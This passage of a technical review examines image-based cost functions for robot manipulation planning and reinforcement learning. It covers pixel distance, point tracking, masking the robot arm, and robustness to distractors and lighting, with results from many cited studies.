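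Matching works best when the object has not moved far between the two images. Early in a push the start image gives the better estimate, and near the end the goal image does. The planner combines them by looking at colour. If $e_i$ is the colour difference between the marked pixel and the pixel that the network matched to it, the weight of estimate $i$ is

$$\lambda_i=\frac{1/e_i}{\sum_j 1/e_j},\qquad C=\sum_i\lambda_i C_i ,$$

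where $C_i$ is the expected-distance cost computed from that estimate. With colour errors of 0.1 for the start image and 0.4 for the goal image, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Colour comparison thus returns to the method, but only to judge which estimate to trust. Progress towards the goal remains a distance in the image.

These weights do not help when two objects have the same colour. If a second red cup stands on the table, the network may match the marked pixel to the wrong cup, and the colour error will still be small. The planner then gives the wrong position a high weight. Ebert and colleagues point out this problem.

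They compared three ways of updating the point, one of which used an off-the-shelf object tracker from the OpenCV software library. The robot could push objects but not grasp them. It succeeded if it left the object within 15 pixels of its goal, or about 7.5 centimetres.

| How the planner updates the point | Short pushes (15 cm) | Long pushes (30 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| The video-prediction model's own forecast | 83% | 20% |
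| OpenCV tracker | 83% | 45% |
| Registration to the start and goal images | 83% | 66% |

The success threshold for short pushes was generous, since the robot only had to cover half the distance. This may partly explain the equal scores, although the three methods also performed about equally at other thresholds. On long pushes, the advantage over the model's own forecast is clear. The lead over the OpenCV tracker is less certain, because 21 percentage points is only about four of the 20 tasks. That lead also disappeared when the robot could grasp, which it chose to do in most trials. A held object moves with the gripper and is less likely to slide unexpectedly, so tracking errors may matter less.

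A simulator knows the block's true position, so a simulated test with 50 block-pushing tasks could measure how well planning works with perfect tracking. Planning with registration came fairly close to that level and did far better than planning with the model's own forecast. Most of the remaining failures in that test must therefore come from the predictions or the search.

### Depth and the work left to the user

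A point in a single image can correspond to many positions in space. If the user marks a destination higher in the picture, the robot could move the cup there by lifting it or by pushing it farther across the table. The Berkeley group resolved this with two ordinary webcams at different angles. The user marks the point and its destination in both views, and the planner combines the costs with the same $\lambda$ weights. In one demonstration, a person knocked a stuffed animal out of the gripper while the robot was moving it to a position in 3D space, and the robot grasped it again and finished the task.

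In the basic version, the user clicks twice and needs no photograph of the finished task. For registration to a goal image, someone has to arrange the scene, photograph it, and mark the object in the picture. A second camera doubles the marking. The user also has to know which points matter. Neither clicks nor a goal image can express a relation such as the fork being to the right of the plate. For such tasks, Ebert and colleagues used a classifier trained on a few example images.

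With a single video-prediction model, the method attempted ten difficult pushing and grasping tasks and six cloth-folding tasks, and brought the designated pixel within 15 pixels of its goal in 75 per cent of them. A hand-written controller that grasped at the first click and carried the object to the second succeeded in three tasks (18.75 per cent), even though it had a calibrated camera. Neither method tracked the point during this comparison.

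None of these papers tested pixel distance and the pixel-tracking cost on the same tasks. Their tests compare versions of the tracking method with one another and with simple controllers. The case against whole-image comparison rests on the argument about area and overlap and on failures the researchers saw in practice. These are good evidence of why whole-image comparison can fail, but they don't show how much the two methods differ in performance.

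### One cost for many robots

The cost isn't specific to one arm, so researchers could reuse it when they changed the hardware. For *RoboNet*, Dasari, Ebert and colleagues (2019) collected about 162,000 recordings from seven kinds of robot and trained video-prediction models on them. Their planner used the expected distance, averaged over 15 predicted steps, and took the point's current position from the model's own forecast. They knew registration was more accurate but preferred the simpler method.

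Dasari and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a few hundred recordings of each robot missing from the training data. With 400 recordings each, a Kuka arm and a Franka arm both succeeded in 40 per cent of object-moving tasks, compared with 10 and 20 per cent for models trained on those recordings alone. A Baxter robot reached 58 per cent after training on all the other robots and 83 per cent after training only on the Sawyer, which looks more like it. They attribute much of the poor performance to inaccurate predictions from models too small for such varied data, and a better cost function could not have corrected those errors.

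### Point trackers in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems separate tracking from video prediction. Many use CoTracker3, a network from 2024 that follows many points through a video at once. It estimates whether each point is visible and infers the positions of hidden points from visible ones and earlier images. This addresses occlusion more directly than the skip connection did.

*An Integrated Visual Servoing Framework for Precise Robotic Pruning Operations* (2025) describes the closest successor to the original click-based method, a robot that prunes orchard trees. The user selects a point on a branch, CoTracker3 tracks it, and the controller moves the arm to centre the point in the image, stopping when the point is within 20 centimetres of the camera. The error is again a distance in the image, but the system doesn't need prediction because moving the camera shifts the point in the image, whereas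 a cup across the table moves only after the arm reaches it.

For planning, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *PointWorld*, moved the idea into three dimensions. Their network takes an image with depth measurements and a planned arm movement, and it predicts how every visible point in the scene will move over ten steps of 0.1 seconds. A person or a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) picks a set $K$ of points on the object and gives each a target position $g_i$. The task cost is the mean squared distance between the predicted positions $p_i$ and their targets:

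$$C_{\text{task}}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\lVert p_i-g_i\rVert^2 .$$

Depth removes the ambiguity that once required a second webcam, and the software deletes the robot's own pixels before it builds the scene. But the system needs a calibrated depth camera and a geometric description of the robot, and Finn and Levine's method needed neither. With one trained model and no demonstrations, a Franka arm pushed rigid objects, handled cloth and hinged objects, and used tools.

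Weighting by area was also a problem during training. Most points in a scene stay still, so an ordinary average of prediction errors gives little signal about the few that move. Huang and colleagues therefore gave moving points more weight. This is harder for a planner with only a goal image, because the arm moves too and would also get more weight.

Other systems no longer need a person to mark a destination. *Dream2Flow* (Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a video generator the current image and a written instruction, and the generator makes a video of the task, usually with a human hand doing the work. CoTracker3 follows points on the object through this video, and depth estimates turn the tracks into 3D paths. The planner then minimises the squared distance between the real object's predicted points and the matching points along these paths. Because the method tracks only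 the object, the robot can move it without copying the hand.

The same tracks can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. In a simulated door-opening task, the reward increased as the door moved further along the generated motion. A second term rewarded moving the hand towards the object, which provides a signal before contact, when the pixel-tracking cost is flat. A Franka arm trained this way opened the door in 100 of 100 trials, compared with 99 for an arm trained with a reward computed from the simulator's true state. The two rewards also performed about equally on a four-legged robot and a humanoid. This is strong evidence that tracked points can replace true positions, at least for one task in which the object can move in only one way.

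On a physical robot, *Dream2Flow* put bread into a bowl in 8 of 10 trials, opened a toaster oven in 8 and covered a bowl with a scarf in 3. Across 60 real trials, including some with changed objects and backgrounds, 12 failures came from the generated video, for example when an object changed shape halfway through. Four came from lost tracks, after severe rotations or when an object left the picture, and four from the robot's execution. The video, which sets the destination, therefore caused more failures than the tracking. Methods in which a person clicks on the destination avoid these video errors.

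Predicting the motion of many points is also more useful than predicting a single position and angle. In a simulated task with a T-shaped block, Dharmarajan and colleagues succeeded in 52 of 100 trials with a model that predicted the motion of individual points, but in only 12 with one that predicted the block's position and angle. The number of points seems to matter less once there are enough. *GenFlowRL* (2025), which also rewards a robot for matching generated object motion, reports similar results with 32, 64 and 128 points.

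Modern trackers still lose points. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) tracks a 32 × 32 grid of points through videos of people and draws a new grid when more than 30 per cent of the points on the relevant objects have disappeared. Drawing new grids more often would keep more points in view, but it would also shorten the tracks, and CoTracker3 performs worse on very short tracks. A new grid suits a system that learns general motion, but a planner that has to move one particular point to a fixed destination would still need to find that point again.

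Several systems from 2026 predict tracks without using them as a cost. In *TrAct* (2026), a policy proposes actions and the tracks they should produce, a video model turns the tracks into images, and a vision-language model scores those images against the instruction. *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (2026) generates tracks, images and actions jointly. *Predicted Futures Are Not Enough* (2026) cautions that training a network to predict motion does not directly train it to get the final position right, and its own system learns the final pose as a separate target.

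Evaluation has a related problem, because the same tracker may supply both the training data and the score. *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (2026) uses *PointWorld*'s predictions to guide video models and measures the error in object motion with CoTracker3, which also produced *PointWorld*'s training labels. The paper therefore repeats the measurement with AllTracker, which has a different design and different training data. Guidance from *PointWorld*'s predictions still gave a lower error than guidance from a rendering of the robot alone, by 11.5 per cent for one video model and 7.1 per cent for another.

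## The robot arm in the goal image

A planner that compares whole images often matches the arm's pose and ignores smaller objects, because the arm and its shadows account for most of the error. In 2018, Ebert and colleagues gave this failure as their reason for using other cost functions, but they reported no experiment on it.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured the imbalance between arm and object. They used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and placed the arm and the object independently in 30 configurations per task. They compared the error from having only the hand out of place, by 5 centimetres, with the error from having only the object out of place, by the margin that separates success from failure in that task. Across nine tasks, the hand error produced a raw-pixel distance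 6.3 to 35 times as large as the object error did. A smaller hand movement would give lower ratios, but moving the hand 5 centimetres from its pose in the goal image doesn't affect whether a drawer is open. Features from pretrained vision networks generally lowered the ratio but didn't remove the imbalance.

### Leaving the arm in the picture or taking it out

If the goal photograph includes the robot arm, the pixel-distance cost favours matching the arm's pose, which is easier than moving the object. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025), which still uses pixel distance as one of its planning costs, reports that when the task is to carry an object from A to B, this cost usually guides the robot straight to B. The cost works well for single-step tasks, such as pressing a button. For longer tasks, the system adds a second cost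 based on the current subgoal, which a vision-language model picks, such as first the bottle and then the bowl it belongs in.

Leaving the arm out of the goal image creates a different problem, because every visible arm pixel then counts as an error. In the worked example, the arm adds 100 to the squared distance whenever it is fully in view, and the misplaced object adds 18. The squared distance is therefore 100 if the robot pushes the object into place and keeps its arm in view, but only 18 if it withdraws the arm without moving the object. Even pulling the arm 4 pixels past the edge of the image lowers the squared distance by 20, more than moving the object into place does. Pushing the object and then withdrawing the arm would bring the distance to zero, but the planner would again have to predict the whole sequence.

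Some earlier systems kept the arm out of every image, including those the robot took while working. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Know Thyself* that the robot then has to enter the scene, act, and move back out of the camera's view at every step. This makes control very slow and rules out tasks that need dynamic motion.

Sakib and colleagues kept the arm in the goal image and chose a pose that was useful to copy. Their planner compared features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and predicted outcomes with the simulator, so prediction errors could not affect the results. When given the final goal image, it solved none of 72 episodes that required moving an object. They then replaced the goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode, and the planner solved 65 of the 72 with the same objective and search. Copying the arm's pose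 from the middle of a successful push also moves the object.

That test used a demonstration of the same task the robot had to solve, so its result is an upper bound. For practical use, Sakib and colleagues search the prediction model's training recordings for a route from the current image to the goal, and aim at a frame a little way along it. In a simulated task with a T-shaped block and goals 150 steps away, this raised success from 5 to 71 per cent. When the route could jump freely between recordings, success reached only 30 per cent, even though the targets were still nearby. A typical jump shifted the block by 22 pixels with no recorded push between the two positions, so copying the arm's pose did not move the block to its new position.

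### Separating the robot from the rest of the image

Hu and colleagues removed the arm from the comparison by calculation. Sensors in a robot's joints measure its pose precisely, and the manufacturer usually supplies a 3D model of its shape. Once the camera's position relative to the robot is known, software can render where the arm must appear in the image. The result is a mask, an image of the same size with a 1 at every robot pixel and a 0 elsewhere. The planning cost then has two terms:

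$$C=\lambda\,\lVert \hat r-r_g\rVert+\lVert \hat o_w-o_{w,g}\rVert .$$

The first term compares the robot's predicted state $\hat r$, such as the gripper's position, with a goal state $r_g$. The second is a pixel distance between the predicted and goal images, excluding the robot's pixels. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the arm's pose matters. For pushing, the researchers set it to zero. For picking up and placing a block, they scaled it so the two terms had roughly equal weight, since the robot term alone made the planner position the arm and ignore the block.

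Their video-prediction model uses the same division. It receives images with the robot blacked out, along with masks of the arm's current and next positions. Training penalises errors only outside the arm. The software calculates the arm's movement from the arm's geometry, so a model trained on one robot can in principle work with another.

The researchers checked this in transfer tests. They trained on a WidowX200, an inexpensive arm with five joints, then ran the planner on a simulated Fetch arm and a real Franka arm, each with seven joints, without any data from either. The goal images showed the object in place and no robot. A push counted as successful if the object ended within 5 centimetres of its goal, and the limit for a placement was 2.5 centimetres.

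| Prediction model | Cost | Fetch, pushing (simulated) | Fetch, pick-and-place (simulated) | Franka, pushing (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixel distance | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 |
| Robot-aware | Pixel distance | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 |
| Standard | Split cost | 12/20 | 4/20 | 6/30 |
| Robot-aware | Split cost | 18/20 | 8/20 | 22/30 |
| Standard, trained on several robots | Pixel distance | – | – | 11/30 |
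| Robot-aware, trained on several robots | Split cost | – | – | 27/30 |

The better prediction model made no difference when the cost was pixel distance. Even the standard model succeeded in some trials of every task when the split cost was used. The arms that minimised pixel distance tended to retract to their base, as expected from the arithmetic for a goal image with no robot in it.

### How fair the comparison was

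Goal images without a robot are the worst case for pixel distance, and the split cost was designed for them. Hu and colleagues note that planners of this kind usually need a goal image with the arm in a plausible final pose, but none of these tests gave pixel distance one. The zeros therefore show how badly hiding can affect a planner, but not how often it would have succeeded with the arm in the picture. In pick-and-place, the split cost also used a goal position for the gripper, which a robot-free image does not contain.

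Pairing pixel distance with the robot-aware model has a further weakness. Training never corrects the colours the model produces inside the arm's outline, so a distance that includes those pixels may be comparing meaningless colours.

The standard model was also at a disadvantage with unfamiliar robots because it had learned to generate images of only one arm. After training on about 83,000 videos of several robots, it succeeded 11 times out of 30 with pixel distance and the same kind of goal image, so retraction is not inevitable. With the same training, the robot-aware system succeeded 27 times out of 30, but it used a different model as well as a different cost function, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cost function alone.

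In a separate simulation, Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of the cost by letting the planner use the simulator's own physics in place of a learned model. They gave it 100 pushing tasks with the Fetch arm. Each goal image showed one of three objects moved by 10 centimetres, without the robot. The planner brought the object within 1 centimetre of its goal in 95 per cent of the tasks with the split cost and in 16 per cent with pixel distance. Even with perfect predictions, the planner that used pixel distance chose actions that moved the robot out of the scene.

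By contrast, the standard model with pixel distance did nearly as well as the robot-aware system on the training robot, the WidowX200. In the same simulated tasks, it succeeded in 86 of 100 pushes and 9 of 20 placements, compared with 92 and 11 for the robot-aware system. Hu and colleagues describe the set-up as otherwise identical to the transfer tests, so these goal images also lacked the robot.

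Several differences could explain why pixel distance did so well here and so badly with perfect physics. The WidowX200 is smaller than the Fetch arm and covers less of the picture. The tolerance in the pushing tests was 5 centimetres instead of 1. Also, the planner can lower the cost by hiding the arm only if it finds actions that move the arm out of view. As long as the whole arm stays visible against a plain table, it adds about the same amount to every candidate's cost, and the object can determine the ranking. The experiments do not separate these explanations, but they show that a robot-free goal image makes pixel distance unreliable, though not always useless.

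The simulated pushes also started with the gripper within about a centimetre of directly behind the block. This avoided the stretch before contact where both cost functions are flat, which masking the arm does not remove.

With the split cost, anyone can demonstrate the goal. In five tests, the goal image was the last frame of a video of a person pushing an object. The person's arm was still in view and was masked manually. Using the same prediction model, the robot reached all five goals with the split cost and none with pixel distance.

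### What a robot mask misses

A cost that ignores robot pixels also ignores whatever the robot covers. In the worked example, the arm is 20 pixels wide and the object is 6. If the object and its destination are no more than 14 pixels apart, the arm can cover both and hide the entire error. The cost is then zero, as if the robot had finished the task. Hu and colleagues recognised this risk but did not find it to be a problem in practice, because their search was strong enough to find the true solution, which had a lower cost in their tasks. Adding a second camera, which may still have a view of the object, raised success in simulated pick-and-place from 8 to 14 out of 20.

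The mask can also cover pixels that don't show the robot. Joint angles give the arm's position but not whether something is in front of it, so if a large object stands between the camera and the arm, part of the object is masked as robot. A depth camera can correct this. The mask is rendered from the arm's shape, so it leaves out shadows, which Ebert and colleagues named alongside the arm, and they remain in the comparison.

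Calibration is easy when the robot is available, because a printed marker is enough to locate the camera. For old recordings, Hu and colleagues had to label the gripper by hand in a few dozen images from each viewpoint.

### Keeping only the object

Removing the robot still leaves the table, the walls and everything else in the comparison. In *ROLL*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) kept only the object. They recorded 2,000 images of a simulated robot moving at random in a scene without objects, then used them to train standard software to model the still background and a network to recognise the robot. When an object later appears on the table, the system removes the background and the robot, and the remaining pixels should belong to the object.

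An autoencoder turns this cut-out into an embedding, and the reward is the negative squared distance between the embeddings of the current and goal cut-outs. The goal and the reward leave out the arm, but the policy still receives the whole scene because it needs to see the arm to control it.

Wang and colleagues compared *ROLL* with Skew-Fit, a 2019 method that computes its reward from an embedding of the entire image. The five simulated tasks were pushing a puck, pushing it around hurdles in two layouts, opening a door and picking up a ball. In the hurdle tasks, the Skew-Fit policy aligned the arm with the goal image but left the puck in the wrong place, while *ROLL* aligned the puck. *ROLL* learned faster and finished closer to the goal in every task except door opening, where the final results were similar. Both methods use latent distances, so the experiment doesn't compare pixel distance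 with an object mask. It does show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can match the arm rather than the object, as Ebert and colleagues saw in planning.

An object-only reward fails when the arm hides the object, since the cut-out is then nearly empty. Wang and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network, which carries over information from earlier images. During training, they erased part of the object in one image and penalised any change in the embeddings from that moment on. In a test with 85 per cent of the puck's pixels erased, the system estimated the puck's position with an error of about 1 centimetre. The error was 2.2 centimetres without the penalty and 3.1 centimetres without the recurrent network.

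The method assumes a fixed camera and a still background, and it treats anything new in the scene as the object. The robot-recognition network worked better when its training images contained artificial distractors made from the outlines of objects similar to those in the tests. This weakens the claim that the system needs no prior information about the object.

Newer systems compare the masks themselves. *Learning Latent Volumetric Dynamics for Multimodal Goal-Conditioned Robot Manipulation of Hair* (2025) converts a picture of the desired hairstyle into a hair mask and projects the predicted hair onto the same image plane. Its cost function is the Chamfer distance, which matches each pixel in one mask to the nearest pixel in the other and averages the distances. Neither mask includes the arm. Unlike pixel distance, the Chamfer distance keeps growing as the two shapes move further apart.

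For a rigid object, the distance between the centres of the two masks can serve the same purpose. This is a pixel-tracking cost in which the software finds the point. In *DOCK*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested it on 21 placement tasks in simulated kitchens and counted a task as solved if the object ended within 15 centimetres of its goal. The simulator supplied the predicted outcomes and perfect masks. The table compares mask costs with latent distance over the whole image, computed with the pretrained network DINOv3.

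| Cost | Solved, arm removed from images | Mean final distance | Solved, arm visible | Mean final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image latent distance | 8/21 | 41.2 cm | 3/21 | 48.7 cm |
| Distance between mask centres | 9/21 | 19.4 cm | 8/21 | 23.2 cm |
| Mask centres and mask size | 10/21 | 17.9 cm | 7/21 | 26.9 cm |
| True object position | 15/21 | 12.6 cm | 15/21 | 12.6 cm |

The masks roughly halved the final distance, and their advantage in solved tasks was larger when the arm was visible. They did not perform as well as the true position, partly because a mask's centre gives little information about depth. An arm in front of the object also shifts the centre of its visible part. The planner failed on six tasks even when it used the true position, so a better cost alone would probably not have solved those.

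Liu and Ding also used the masks to weight the patch-by-patch comparison of DINOv3 features, with each patch weighted by how much of the object it contained in either image. This solved only 3 tasks without the arm and 1 with it, fewer than the unweighted comparison. Restricting the comparison to the object was not enough because the cost still measured differences in appearance at fixed positions, not how far the object had to move.

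### Masks without a picture of the result

A mask can also replace the goal image altogether. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks*, add a mask of the target object to every camera image and reward the policy for making it larger. If the mask fills a share $m$ of the image, the reward is

$$R=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10m}}-1 ,$$

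which gives about 0.05 when the object fills 1 per cent of the picture and 0.46 when it fills 10 per cent. The camera sits near the robot's hand, so the object looks larger as the hand approaches. The published version, *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), states that the size reward assumes such a camera. From a fixed camera above the table, the object would stay nearly the same size, and an approaching arm might even cover it.

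With perfect masks from a simulator, the policies came within 10 centimetres of the target in 99.9 per cent of trials, for both familiar and new objects. Those policies learned from the true distance to the object, so this result supports using masks to specify the target but does not test the size reward. In a separate comparison, the size reward performed about as well as the true distance.

In the harder task of picking objects up, the policy earned the size reward only when the mask lay between the gripper's fingers, which encouraged it to line up the grasp. Nine of eleven training runs exceeded 90 per cent success, compared with two of eleven for policies that used the object's 3D position as the goal and distance as the reward. Once both fingers touched the object, rewards for contact and height replaced the size reward, so the mask guided only the approach. None of these tasks required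 putting an object in a particular place, which a goal image usually specifies.

On a real Franka arm, the result depended on which detector drew the masks. With Detic, a pretrained detector that finds objects by name, the policy learned to reach four objects in about 60,000 steps. The policy failed with another detector, Grounding DINO, which often marked objects that were not there. Shahriar and colleagues report that the policy pursued the reward from these false masks instead of reaching the target.

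## Distractors, backgrounds and lighting

Even if the comparison excludes the arm, it still includes the rest of the room. After the goal photograph is taken, someone may put a box on the table, a cloud may cover the sun, or a colleague may walk past. The harm from such a change depends on its size and on what the robot can do about it. Some differences from the goal image stay the same whatever the robot does. Others vary during the attempt for reasons outside its control. The robot can also cause or remove some differences, for example by casting a shadow or knocking something over.

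### A box that was not in the photograph

Suppose the new box is 10 pixels square in the worked example and 0.5 darker than the table. It adds 100 × 0.25 = 25 to the squared distance, more than the 18 for a fully misplaced object. If the robot never moves or covers the box, every image gets the same extra amount $K$:

$$S=S_{\text{task}}+K .$$

This constant does not change the ranking of images, so the planner makes the same choices with or without the box. If all attempts last equally long, the constant also shifts a reinforcement learner's total reward by the same amount for every policy. If an attempt can end early, the constant matters because each extra step subtracts another 25 from the total reward, so the learner gains by finishing quickly, even if it finishes badly.

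Success thresholds are more fragile. A threshold of 9 accepts the object anywhere within 3 pixels of its destination, but with the box on the table, a perfect arrangement scores 25. Raising the threshold to 34 corrects for the box, but if someone then removes the box, an object the robot has never touched scores 18 and counts as a success.

With rescaled rewards, the box leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the differences between rewards smaller. It multiplies every exponential reward with $\sigma=6$ by $e^{-25/6}$, so a finished task earns 0.016 instead of 1. If the reward uses the square root of the distance, the box shrinks the gap between an untouched object and a finished task from 4.24 to 1.56.

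This assumes that the robot leaves the box alone. Pushing the box out of view lowers the squared distance by 25, whereas pushing the object into place lowers it by only 18, so a planner with time for one push would push the box. The result would correctly match the photograph, which shows a table without a box, but the person probably didn't mean to ask for the box to be removed.

### Movement outside the robot's control

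Suppose a second robot arm, as large as the first, works at the same table. Half the time it is where the goal image shows it and adds nothing to the squared distance. The rest of the time it is somewhere else and adds 200. The first robot can't influence this, so the average penalty is the same for every policy. But the penalty has a standard deviation of 100, while the scores for a finished task and an untouched object differ by 18. If the learner scores one image per attempt, it needs about 250 attempts with each policy before that difference reaches two standard errors.

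Independent noise in each pixel nearly cancels, but a moving distractor changes hundreds of pixels together.

Tuning the exponential reward doesn't solve the problem. With $\sigma=6$, the reward is practically zero whenever the second arm is out of place. With $\sigma=200$, some reward remains, but the second arm's movement lowers it by 63 per cent, while leaving the object untouched lowers it by only 9 per cent.

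A planner has an advantage here over a reinforcement learner because it compares action sequences that all start from the same camera image. If its model predicts the same movement of the second arm for every sequence, the distractor again adds only a constant to each distance. However, *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) reports that objects and backgrounds rarely seen in training can make a model predict things that would not happen, which leads the planner to pick the wrong actions.

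### A brighter room

Lighting affects every pixel at once. If the room becomes brighter by $b$ after the goal photograph, the squared distance becomes

$$\sum_p (I_p+b-G_p)^2=\sum_p (I_p-G_p)^2+2b\sum_p (I_p-G_p)+Nb^2 .$$

The last term is a constant, and it is large because $N$ counts every pixel in the image. With $b=0.07$ and 4,096 pixels, it is about 20, more than the penalty for a fully misplaced object. In general, brightening adds a larger penalty than fully misplacing an object of area $A$ and contrast $c$ when $b$ exceeds $c\sqrt{2A/N}$. Raising the camera resolution does not change this threshold, because $A$ and $N$ grow in proportion.

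The middle term changes the ranking. It is $2b$ times the difference in total brightness between the current and goal images, so in a brightened room darker images tend to have a lower squared distance. A patch of bare table now differs from the goal image by $b$ and adds $b^2$ per pixel. If the robot covers it with something darker by $c$, each pixel adds $(b-c)^2$ instead, which is lower whenever $c$ is less than $2b$. The reduction is greatest at $c=b$, where the cover exactly cancels the extra light.

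The arm in the worked example is too dark to benefit from this at $b=0.07$, but its shadow may not be too dark. A faint shadow that darkens 1,000 pixels of table by 0.07 lowers the squared distance by 4.9, as much as pushing the object 1.6 pixels closer once it overlaps its destination. The planner would therefore be rewarded for holding the arm where it shades the table.

Sliding the object across a plain table leaves the total brightness unchanged, so the penalty for misplacing it stays at 18 when the lighting changes. The penalty for an object that has left the picture is 9 under the original lighting, 11.5 in the brighter room, and 6.5 in a room that is darker by the same amount. Dimming the lights therefore increases the incentive to push the object off the table.

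One correction is to subtract each image's average brightness before comparing them. This removes a uniform $b$ completely and has almost no effect on the other penalties in the example. But if light from a window makes half the image 0.14 brighter, subtracting the average leaves that half 0.07 too bright and the other half 0.07 too dark, and the squared distance is still about 20. Lamps also brighten pale surfaces more than dark ones, which a single subtraction can't undo. With automatic exposure, the robot's own movements can change the apparent lighting, because the camera may brighten everything else when a dark arm enters the picture.

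### Learning to ignore what the robot cannot control

Correcting the images one nuisance at a time requires someone to anticipate each nuisance. In 2018, Warde-Farley and colleagues instead trained a reward to respond only to what the policy can influence. Their method is called DISCERN (Discriminative Embedding Reward Networks).

The policy receives a goal image $g$ from a store of 1,024 images that it has seen before, and acts for a fixed number of steps. A second network then looks at the final image $s$ and has to pick out the goal from five candidates, the real one and four decoys $d_k$ from the same store. It does this by computing an embedding $\phi$ of length 1 for each image and comparing their directions:

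$$q=\frac{\exp\left(5\,\phi(s)\cdot\phi(g)\right)}{\exp\left(5\,\phi(s)\cdot\phi(g)\right)+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\exp\left(5\,\phi(s)\cdot\phi(d_k)\right)} .$$

The product $\phi(s)\cdot\phi(g)$ is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the real goal matches perfectly and the decoys are all at right angles, $q$ is 97 per cent. If all five match equally well, $q$ is 20 per cent, the same as guessing. Training adjusts the embedding to raise $q$. The policy receives a reward of $\max(0,\phi(s)\cdot\phi(g))$ after the last step.

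In *Seaquest*, the fish swim on their own, so their positions in the final image are usually unrelated to those in the goal image and don't help the network find the right candidate. The submarine's position does help if the policy has learned to steer towards the goal. Training therefore favours an embedding that keeps the submarine and drops the fish, even though nobody has labelled either.

At the start of training the policy can't steer, so nothing in the final image identifies the goal. To get learning started, the software relabels a quarter of the old attempts, replacing the goal with one of the attempt's last three images and giving the full reward of 1. The fish barely move between these images, so their positions do help to identify the goal, which works slightly against the method's purpose.

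In preliminary tests, both the learned reward and goal relabelling were necessary. With relabelled goals but no learned reward, the policy reached 12 per cent of the goals in *Seaquest* and 11.4 per cent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same as random play. With the learned reward but no relabelling, it reached 11.4 and 8 per cent respectively.

With both parts in place, the policy succeeded much more reliably than with the exponential pixel-distance reward or two other comparison rewards. One used an embedding trained to reconstruct the policy's own image features, so it differed mainly in its training objective. Training for reconstruction encourages the embedding to encode the fish. The other came from a network trained to distinguish a pair of identical goal images from a pair containing the final image and the goal. The network can use any visible mismatch to do this, including fish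 in different places.

In Warde-Farley and colleagues' *Seaquest* examples, the policy matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish. The success rates measure only the position of the submarine or the human figure, which suits the task but doesn't directly test what the reward ignores.

DISCERN's mixed results on simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite show what its reward can leave out. In each task, each policy attempted each of 100 goal images 20 times. On cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. In a task where a robot finger spins a loose object, it matched the finger's pose but neglected the object. The comparison methods did not reliably match even the cart or the finger. No method reached a meaningful share of the goals in a task where a simulated arm handles a ball.

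The finger task shows a risk for robots that have to move objects. If a policy rarely manages to move the cup, the cup's final position carries little information about the goal, and the embedding can drop it as it dropped the fish. DISCERN separates what the policy can already control from everything else, but a person who photographs a cup in a new place wants the robot to control something it may not have learned to control yet.

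Pixel distance was still useful for keeping the stored goal images varied. In one version of the method, the software favoured images that were far from the rest by this measure, which greatly widened the range of stored situations, especially early in training. Telling images apart is easier than measuring progress, and the fish interfere with it less.

### Changed backgrounds in recent planners

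Planners in 2026 mostly compare embeddings, but changed backgrounds and distractors still disrupt them. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three such planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to the pose in a goal image. DINO-WM predicts the features of the pretrained network DINOv2, while LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their own embeddings. The researchers changed one visual property at a time, without retraining the models.

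| Colour changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Canvas behind the objects | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Fixed green marking on the canvas | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |

The green marking is only a visual reference in this version of the task, yet the two planners with their own embeddings succeeded less than half as often after it was recoloured. DINO-WM appears steadier, but its success rate was already much lower before the change. These trials started from recordings of random movement. On recordings of expert movement, which resemble the training data, the three planners succeeded in 78 to 94 per cent of trials.

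The test protocol takes the start and goal images from the same recording, so a new canvas colour should appear in both, and pixel distance would subtract most of that change. The embedding planners still fail because their networks were not trained on the new colour. LeWorldModel performed best with backgrounds near the original white and with green ones, perhaps because the marking had made green familiar, and it failed with most other colours. When Maes and colleagues placed plain squares over the image as distractors, the planners tolerated a few, but their performance fell quickly as the number grew.

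Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, found a similar weakness in DINO-WM on a maze task. It succeeded in 80 per cent of 50 trials with the familiar background. Its success rate fell to 72 per cent with a slight background change and to 48 per cent with a strong colour gradient, which resembles uneven lighting. With coloured dots moving through the maze, it was still 78 per cent. In the paper's images of this maze, the direction in which DINOv2 features varied most mainly reflected the background and layout, much as large areas dominate pixel distance.

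The proposed remedy is an extra network that makes the distance between two embeddings match the distance between the states predicted to follow them. Two images that differ only in their background should then have embeddings that are close together, because the same things happen next in both. On the maze task, this version succeeded in 78 per cent of trials with the familiar background, and its success rate barely fell when the background changed.

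On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, the new version succeeded in 18 of 50 trials with the original background, compared with 24 for DINO-WM. With moving distractors, the new version fell only to 15 successes, while DINO-WM fell to 6. Which planner is better therefore depends on how often the scene changes.

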